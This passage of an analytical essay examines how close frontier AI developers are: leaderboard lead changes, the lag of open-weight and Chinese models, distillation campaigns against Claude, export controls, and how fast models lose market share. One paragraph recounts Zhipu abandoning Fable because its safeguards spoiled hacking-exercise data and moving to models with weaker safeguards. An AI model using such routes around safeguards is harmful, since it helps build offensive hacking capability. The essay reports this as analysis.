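| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by late October | September 2026 | about 2 months | Claude Fable 5.2, by 5 |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 9, 2026 | about a week | GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly a tie |

The lead changed hands eleven times, but OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of the time up to November 2026. Rivals passed it now and then, but it soon regained the lead, and before 2026 no rival kept it for even three months. In 2026 Anthropic began to hold the lead for longer. Arbel and Tokson describe developers trading places every month, which overstates the turnover at the very top.

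Two of the eleven lead changes were by less than a point. Epoch's error range is 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus and 121 to 130 for GPT-4, so either model could have been ahead. If Claude 3 Opus's lead is not counted, OpenAI led continuously for the first 15 months.

In the same data, Google passed the score of OpenAI's o1 after 104 days and Anthropic after 156. Both took about seven months to pass o3, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in twelve weeks. Anthropic took 47 days to catch up with GPT-5.5 Pro, which set the record in April 2026, and Google took nearly six months. Catching up with each new OpenAI record has therefore taken Google and Anthropic between 47 days and about seven months, with no obvious trend.

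Google's distance from the leader has varied considerably. In February 2026, its Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than two points behind. By early September, its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, while Anthropic's best scored at least 164. Five weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, three points behind the leader.

Some companies have fallen behind. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best closed model when it was released in July 2024. In August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had 155 points on Epoch's index and xAI's Grok 4.6 had 156. OpenAI had passed both scores about six months earlier. Both models also scored below Kimi K3, from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot. The leading developers look close together partly because people stop calling a developer "leading" when it falls behind. Only three companies, none of them new, have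 ever topped the index.

### A five-point lead that lasted a week

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it scored 174 on Epoch's index, where the previous record was 169. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. Epoch's trend line stood at about 168 in early November, with a 90% range for the next record reaching up to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. The trend line would reach 174 in about April 2027.

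OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index.

The calculation correctly shows that the record takes four months, on average, to rise by five points. It doesn't forecast when the next company will catch up, which is what people usually ask. Developers need months to train and test a model, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in reply to Fable 5.2. Astra must have been nearly finished when Anthropic took the lead.

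A public lead compares release dates, and companies wait for different lengths of time before they release a model:

public lag = true lag + (follower's waiting time − leader's waiting time)

Release dates can misstate the gap between developers because outsiders rarely know how long each developer had its model working before release. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 one week before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If Anthropic had its model working five weeks before release and OpenAI one week before, Anthropic's true lead would be five weeks. If those waiting times were reversed, OpenAI would have been first by three weeks.

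At least one lead in the record may have been illusory for this reason. According to the table, OpenAI led from December 2025 until June 2026. But in April Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited set of organizations because of its hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart list its score on a cybersecurity version of the index as 165, against 162 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month. Anthropic didn't offer a model of that class to everyone until June, when Claude Fable 5 took first place. It still releases its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved organizations.

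Commercial and safety decisions also affect when developers release models. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, rivals appeared to catch up partly because Anthropic held back.

The public record is a seriously limited guide to the finish-line argument, because a developer whose AI speeds up its own research would use its best model internally first. Its lead could grow for months while the models it sold stayed level with its competitors'.

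### How far behind are the followers?

Raschka's figure of three months for how far the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is behind depends on the date, because the lag grows each day until a better open model comes out. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4 and 93 days by December 3. Several of the main open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch.

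Epoch estimates that open models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026, compared with three months and seven points in an earlier estimate. Neither increase is large enough to show that open models are falling further behind.

Two correct measurements of the same lag can differ almost fourfold because they use different indexes. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind the frontier, counting from the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models. On Epoch's index, R1 scored higher than those models, and the first model to match it was the full o1, released only 34 days before R1.

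A bigger worry is that the tests make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, probably because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test. If that is right, the headline figure of three months is probably too short, and may be only half the true gap.

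The lag is also longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October 2026. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, while the leaders had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models on its own cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for the best open models through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened again.

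A developer seven months behind the leader can still have a model with abilities that matter. Bogaart and colleagues report an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. If winning the race required an ability that other developers lacked, the leader would have to use that ability before models like this one arrived.

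*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. "Rarely more than" describes an upper limit, so his estimate is compatible with an average lag of three or four months. Amodei can also see Anthropic's unreleased models, which the indexes leave out. But he was arguing that delaying Anthropic's next model by six weeks was a real sacrifice, and a closer race makes that sacrifice look larger.

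The lag of Chinese models is easy to confuse with that of open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Neither releasing weights nor being American brings a company close to the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

### When two laboratories find the same thing

Scores are an indirect way to compare developers. When two developers solve the same hard problem at nearly the same time, that is also evidence of how close they are.

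On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but without the minus signs. Both companies also supplied versions that a computer can check line by line.

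If OpenAI had been a year behind Anthropic in mathematics, it probably wouldn't have released its own proof of such a problem on the same day. However, OpenAI released its proof second, possibly because Anthropic had released one. The shared date shows that both companies had a proof by November 23, but it is weak evidence of who found one first, since Anthropic might have had its proof for a month by then.

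A second case followed within two weeks. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the weaknesses may be different, and one company's discovery could be far more serious than the other's. The joint announcement also doesn't show when each company made its discovery.

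Even so, the cryptography announcement gives some evidence about models that no public index covers. Two companies had private models that could produce new results in a field human experts had studied for decades. That makes a very large hidden gap between the companies less likely, at least in mathematics.

Two cases are not many, and people are more likely to notice a coincidence than the lack of one. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic credits its new models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. If OpenAI's models had failed on the same problems, that would be evidence of a gap, but nobody would list it because OpenAI would have had no reason to announce the failure. In a fair test, the leading models would get the same unsolved problems and the same computing budget, and their failures would be published.

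### What an average can hide

Comparisons of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026 give different results. The two are roughly tied on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable first and Astra second, though Astra leads on robotics planning and building interactive 3D scenes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but call it bad at software engineering.

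In the fourth comparison, Epoch gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong reports that OpenAI's Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Fable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a month earlier the two companies' previous models had shared the lead at 65%. Anthropic therefore gained 17 points on this test in a few weeks while OpenAI gained nothing, although Epoch's index showed the two companies level during that time.

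The October round of the work test had eleven tasks, and each model got one attempt at each. If the November round was the same size, 17 points equals slightly less than two tasks, and a little luck could account for much of the difference. Still, models that tie on the index aren't necessarily equally useful.

Indexes tend to make leaders look closer than they are when the best models approach the maximum score on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on a reasoning test and 100% on a hacking test. A better rival could not beat any of those scores by more than two points. Epoch's method reduces this problem by adding harder tests, but only after someone has written them.

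An overall index can also hide opposite strengths, because they cancel out. When Lee had GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, Astra led on mathematics with a record 170 but trailed on software engineering by 164 to 167. Writing and running software is a large part of AI research, so Fable's developer may have been ahead in a skill that matters more for recursive self-improvement, despite trailing overall.

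Scoreboards can also disagree because of ordinary noise. In September 2026, Improvado, a marketing-software company, compared Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra across three of them. The models tied on Artificial Analysis, Fable led within the margin of error on LMArena's leaderboard for AI agents, and Astra led on Epoch. When careful people using sensible methods can't agree on which of two models is better, the gap in general ability is probably small, though the gap in a particular skill may be larger.

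### How much should close competition change anyone's mind?

Short leads are expected in a continuing competition for market share, but a long race that ends late with one winner would produce them too. The record of short leads is evidence against such a race only to the extent that short leads are less likely in it than in a continuing competition.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this record if there is a finish line ÷ chance of this record if there isn't)

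Suppose someone is 40% confident that a finish line still lies ahead, which is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. Suppose also that a record of short leads is 90% likely if AI is an ordinary industry and 70% likely if a finish line lies ahead, since one company might then have started pulling away early. Seeing that record multiplies the odds by 70/90, or about 0.78, which lowers them to 0.52 and lowers confidence from 40% to 34%. These inputs are invented, but any plausible ones give a modest change. Someone who thinks short leads are equally likely in both cases shouldn't change their confidence at all.

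The record is much stronger evidence against a different winner-take-all view, in which leads compound from the start. Under that view, GPT-4's head start in 2023 should have brought OpenAI more users, money and talent, then a better model, and so on until nobody could catch up. If leads this short had only a 20% chance of occurring under that view, someone who began 40% confident in it should now be about 13% confident. OpenAI kept regaining first place, which slightly supports the view, but Anthropic and Google remained close enough to pass it repeatedly.

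The eleven changes of leader are not independent tests of the finish-line view, because someone who believes in a late finish line and expects the first change before the breakthrough also expects the other ten. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply by 0.78 eleven times, which would reduce 40% to about 4%. More years of the same record would add little, unless AI was already doing much of the research in those years. If it was doing so by late 2026, the one-week lead in November is stronger evidence than all the changes of 2024.

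On Bostrom's argument, whether any developer would finish clearly first depends on how its lead compares with the length of the transition. The public record suggests that American companies are weeks to several months apart, which would be more than enough for a clear winner if the transition took days but far too little if it took decades. The record also makes it very hard to say which company would win.

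The case for parity between the United States and China is weaker. The best Chinese models are about three months behind on a general index, six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, and up to a year behind by Amodei's estimate. No Chinese developer has ever led Epoch's index. Someone who thinks the race has a finish line could accept all the evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic and still expect an American company to reach it first.

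## Why do followers catch up, and could they stop?

Most of what a developer needs to build a frontier model is information, which is hard to keep secret. It spreads when developers publish papers, lose staff to competitors or sell access to their models to the public. A leader can close some of these routes, but doing so costs it money, and followers can usually learn through others.

### How discoveries spread

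The transformer spread through a published paper. The leading companies now publish much less about their methods, but papers still spread ideas, including from followers to leaders. In *America First*, mtslive credits Chinese developers with several techniques now central to the design of American models.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research center at Georgetown University, said that a valuable secret about training may be only a sentence long, and that such secrets often move between companies and countries in people's heads. California, home to most of the American developers, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so an engineer can leave one company and immediately join a competitor. Followers don't always gain from this.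 According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the richest companies often hire people away from the others, and junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Open-weight releases let followers catch up even faster, because a competitor can start from the finished model. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on top of Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that, by July 2026, prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

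Shared suppliers keep American developers close to one another in capability. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and a few cloud companies rent them out. Firms such as Mercor sell training data to several leading developers. A developer that finds a better supplier can't expect to be its only customer for long.

Followers can also catch up through theft, and Toner gives three cases. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor. None of these thieves got the weights of a frontier model, which would have saved them the whole cost of training it. But stolen weights lose value quickly, since their owner will soon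 have a better model.

### From o1 to R1

A follower can save years just by learning that something works. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, whereas earlier models had started answering at once. This made o1 much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept the training method secret. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it.

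The release of o1 revealed the most important fact anyway. Researchers had long speculated that letting a model compute for longer before answering would bring new abilities. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 showed this works at scale, so competitors could commit people and chips to it without fearing a dead end. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister first ran in May 1954. John Landy ran a faster mile 46 days later.

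DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its method in January 2025. To train R1, DeepSeek gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check, let the model try each one several times, and adjusted it toward the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. DeepSeek had published this technique, called GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so the four months between o1 and R1 don't measure how long a developer would take starting from nothing.

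Following probably took less computation, too. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Several other developers also had reasoning models within months. Similarly, a small academic team had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

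It is less clear whether DeepSeek also copied. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. But their list of those models leaves out o1, and it includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which all came out after R1 and could only have contributed to later versions. The evidence about V3 is better. Arbel and Tokson note that V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, though some of that could come from web pages full of ChatGPT's answers. R1 probably benefited from OpenAI's older models, but there is only weak evidence that DeepSeek copied the reasoning that made o1 new.

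### Learning from the leader's answers

A follower can distill a model without seeing its weights, because it needs only the model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Distillation is ordinary and often legitimate. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. Many of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, the kind of data a developer needs to train a reasoning model.

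This route can be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The campaigns have since grown. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to two senators, blamed Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days.

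| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude over two weeks in July numbered about 80 times its total in the February report. The increase may only reflect Anthropic getting better at spotting such traffic, and not every exchange was a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own, though they also saved exchanges for training. Banning accounts won't end distillation, as the other two developers' methods show. SenseTime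 bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

Counting exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Nextgov, *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft*, 2026). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, 2026). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

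K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* That is long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stages of training, but much too short to train a large model from scratch. So K3's basic abilities can't have come from Fable, though some may have come from earlier American models.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but Toner thinks it probably isn't even the main reason they keep up. The best data come from DeepSeek's own experiments, in which it distilled R1 into smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics exam, while a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough for this sort of training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion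 from Claude. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower match a leader with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

Toner's view seems closer to the truth. The agencies show that the Chinese companies went to enormous trouble, which suggests that distillation is useful, but a developer still has to build the base model and then train it by trial and error. Once a follower has caught up, it also has nothing left to imitate, so it needs its own discoveries to get ahead.

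### Ways to slow them down

Leaders have started to hide more information. Anthropic now gives Claude's users a summary of the model's reasoning and encrypts the original. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the original, and Anthropic is adding further defenses. When METR, a group that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

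Secrecy probably slows followers. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they had all of the leaders' know-how, they could skip many of those experiments.

A leader can also refuse to sell its best model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, which also kept the model away from distillers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill it or its successor, Mythos 5. Yet *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in late September that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos at hacking. GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's cybersecurity index, but it had come that close in under six months.

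Anthropic describes part of how Zhipu did this. Zhipu's researchers wrote hacking exercises and first tried to get the solutions from Fable. They gave up because Fable's safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to two models whose safeguards they judged weaker. They used another American developer's best model for the solutions and the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. One company's safeguards therefore do little to slow followers while another company sells a model that is nearly as good and has weaker safeguards.

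A lack of computing power probably slows followers more than anything else. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) finds that this has left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. Even a follower that learned all the leader's secrets on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model using them, while the leader continued to advance.

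So far the restrictions have not made Chinese developers fall far behind. By Epoch AI's count, their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the gap in total computing power had not changed much and expected it to narrow little over the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

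Chinese developers can get around the export controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. They can also distill American models, and the controls did not cover distillation as of June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026). In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would allow sanctions on companies that do this, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are, because people credit Chinese innovation for progress that came from American models. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has long campaigned for the controls and benefits from them.

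### Why some leads last for decades

Arbel and Tokson, who think AI knowledge leaks quickly, give two counterexamples in which the leaders stayed ahead for a long time: extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft. They attribute those leads to industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully write down.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, creating plasma that gives off light, which extremely smooth mirrors direct onto the chip. Anyone can read about how this works, but only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. A competitor would need its own specialist suppliers and years of practice at finding faults. Chipmakers began mass production with these machines only around 2019, after decades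 of development.

The theory behind stealth aircraft has been public since 1962, when the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published the mathematics. Engineers at the American company Lockheed later used it to calculate how an aircraft's shape would reflect radar, and the United States had a stealth attack aircraft in service by 1983. China did not fly a stealth fighter until 2011.

AI hardware resembles both cases. TSMC makes the best AI chips with ASML's machines, so a country cut off from both companies faces the lithography problem directly. Toner points out that even stolen chip designs are of limited use without a factory like TSMC's. This dependence helps the United States stay ahead of China, but it can't keep Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, because both labs can buy the chips.

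Building data centers and power stations also takes industrial capacity, but China may have the advantage there. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that China is already better at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure. It describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow," which includes working hard to catch up in chip production.

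Training a model takes tacit knowledge too, such as knowing which small experiments predict the behavior of a large model. But unlike a stealth fighter, the product AI companies sell can help pass this knowledge on to its buyers. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building models, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

### Does a faster leader pull its followers along?

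Arbel and Tokson make a stronger claim than that followers catch up. They argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. A simple model helps to separate the two halves of that claim. Suppose the leader gains g points a year on some index. The follower gains h points a year through its own work, plus a share d of the current gap each year through copying. The gap then settles at the point where the two improve equally fast:

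gap = (g − h) ÷ d, and time lag = gap ÷ g

In the table below, the leader initially gains 14 points a year, roughly the recent trend on Epoch's index. The other inputs are invented. The follower gains 7 points a year by itself, and d is 1 except in the last row.

| Situation | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gains 14 points a year | 7 points | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up to 28 | 21 points | 9 months |
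| Leader slows to 10 | 3 points | under 4 months |
| Leader gains 14, but copying works half as well | 14 points | 12 months |

When the leader doubles its speed, the follower eventually improves at the same 28 points a year, so Arbel and Tokson are right that a faster leader speeds up the follower. But the follower also ends up further behind, in both points and months. A leader's speed would shrink its lead only if its discoveries made copying easier or improved the follower's own research. Arbel and Tokson think o1 had this effect, because it shifted the competition from buying chips, where Chinese developers were weak, to designing algorithms, where they could innovate.

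The model also matters for proposals that American companies slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) argues that people should ask what the gap would become if the United States slowed. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The larger the American part, the more an American slowdown would slow Chinese progress too.

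All this applies to models that followers can access. If the leader withholds its best model for six months, followers copy the public one, and the real lag is six months longer than the public record suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography, so they already have some hidden lead over everyone else. GLM-5.3 is a reason not to assume that this lead is very long, at least in hacking.

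But GLM-5.3's developers could learn from American models. If one American company withholds its best model, it gives up sales that would pay for more chips, while its competitors keep selling theirs and Chinese developers keep learning from them against the competitors' wishes. If all the leading American companies withheld their best models, Chinese developers would have to rely on their own research, on theft and on older models. They would probably catch up more slowly, especially if the restrictions on chips also held.

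## Do customers and profits gather around one developer?

Leads in capability have been short, but a developer with a short lead could still end up with nearly all the customers. This would happen if buyers stayed with whichever developer they started with, or if serving more people made a developer's product cheaper or better. If buyers instead switch whenever a better model comes out, a developer has to keep releasing the best model to keep its income.

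### How fast a model loses its customers

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. A software company that buys through OpenRouter can switch from Claude to GPT by changing one line in its settings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs the marketplace's weekly sales, mostly from archived copies of its public rankings. The data cover 41 developers over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026.

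They tracked individual model versions. A version, such as GPT-4o, is a fixed set of trained parameters that a developer releases on a particular date. It can do exactly the same things a year later, and its price rarely changes, so if it loses customers, the cause is almost certainly something else on the market.

The sample includes 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability among everything on sale when they arrived. Zhang and colleagues started counting four weeks after each version arrived, to give customers time to adopt it. From then, the typical frontier version lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and 96% in a year.

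Even a very large market share did little to protect a model from newer ones. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. Anthropic released its successor in late February, other developers released comparable models in the same weeks, and within a month Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost three quarters of its share. GPT-4o's share fell more gradually, from a peak of 18% to under 1% a year after launch.

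Zhang and colleagues estimate that newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the share a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 10 to 14%, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. For comparison, they used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stayed constant, so any fall in their combined share would measure how much the alternatives had improved.

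The four-fifths figure is a rough estimate based on the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, and the lower end of its 95% range is 63%. If customers see one developer's models as close substitutes for each other, the developer's own newer models account for about a third of the loss, but rivals remain the main cause.

In data on 277 applications, the decline came from apps switching to new models while keeping their users, not from users leaving for apps built on newer models. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter.

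How fast customers switch models depends heavily on what they use them for. The table shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of traffic for each use.

| Use | Share of classified traffic | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 7 months |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
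| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |

A coding agent fails when its model makes a mistake, so its owner has a strong reason to pay for a better model. Translation customers seem to feel much less pressure to upgrade. The average model version they use is 25 weeks old, compared with nine weeks in programming, and many adopt a version months after its release. If models become good enough for most programming, customers may switch models less often there too, and the leading developer at that point could keep them for a long time.

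### A formula for the decline

Zhang and colleagues explain these numbers with a standard economic model of choice, in which each version's share of the market depends on how its capability compares with everyone else's. A version that stands still while its rivals improve loses share at a rate of

decay = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here g is how fast the alternatives improve each year, and s is the version's own share of the market. The term 1 − s appears because only the rest of the market competes with the version. θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, which the paper expresses in standard deviations across the models on sale. The estimate of θ is 2.74, so a version that is one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one gets about fifteen times the share (e^2.74 ≈ 15).

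The best available capability rose by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6% of the market in its first year. So

2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year

The formula predicts a fall of 2.78 log points, which leaves about 6% of the original share (a fall of x log points leaves e^(−x)). In the sales data, the typical frontier version lost 2.56 log points to alternatives in its first year, so the formula overstates the log-point loss by about 8%. It also predicts the average speed of decline across twelve kinds of use, but it fails for translation, where it predicts a steady loss.

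Under the same model, a developer with 90% of the market that stopped improving would lose share slowly at first, because its rivals would start with only a tenth of the market. But their sales relative to its own would grow about seventeenfold in a year, reducing its share to roughly 35%. This calculation goes far beyond any share in the data, but it suggests that even a near-monopolist would have to keep releasing better models.

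A developer that does keep improving can hold a large share with a modest lead. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one with 27% of the market would rise to 46% by moving 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals and drop to 14% by falling the same distance behind. At the recent pace, 0.3 standard deviations equals about three and a half months of progress. By the same calculation, a developer would need a lasting lead of nearly 14 months to hold 90% of the market. No company has had a lead close to that long since Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 in early 2024.

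These calculations leave out customer loyalty. The estimate of θ compares model versions from the same developer, so it excludes any general preference buyers have for one developer over another, such as Anthropic over OpenAI. It measures how quickly a model becomes obsolete, but not whether customers are growing more attached to one company.

### Versions fade faster than developers

OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models, since the ability to switch is the main reason to use it. The data exclude companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly, because they have already tested a particular model with their own systems. In the apps, developers usually move everyone to a new model on the day they release it, so the old version loses its traffic without the developer losing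 any customers.

A version's share can also fall without its revenue falling. Sales on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that ended the year with a twelfth of its original share would have earned as much as at the start. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the big developers. If its sales had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the typical version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

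A developer's position lasts far longer than any of its models because the developer carries its data, methods and infrastructure into the next one. Zhang and colleagues studied 47 releases that improved a developer's standing against the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. They conclude that a developer's capability advantage loses value only a fifth to a sixth as fast as a single model version does. The extra revenue from these gains showed no measurable decline within a year, although that estimate is very imprecise.

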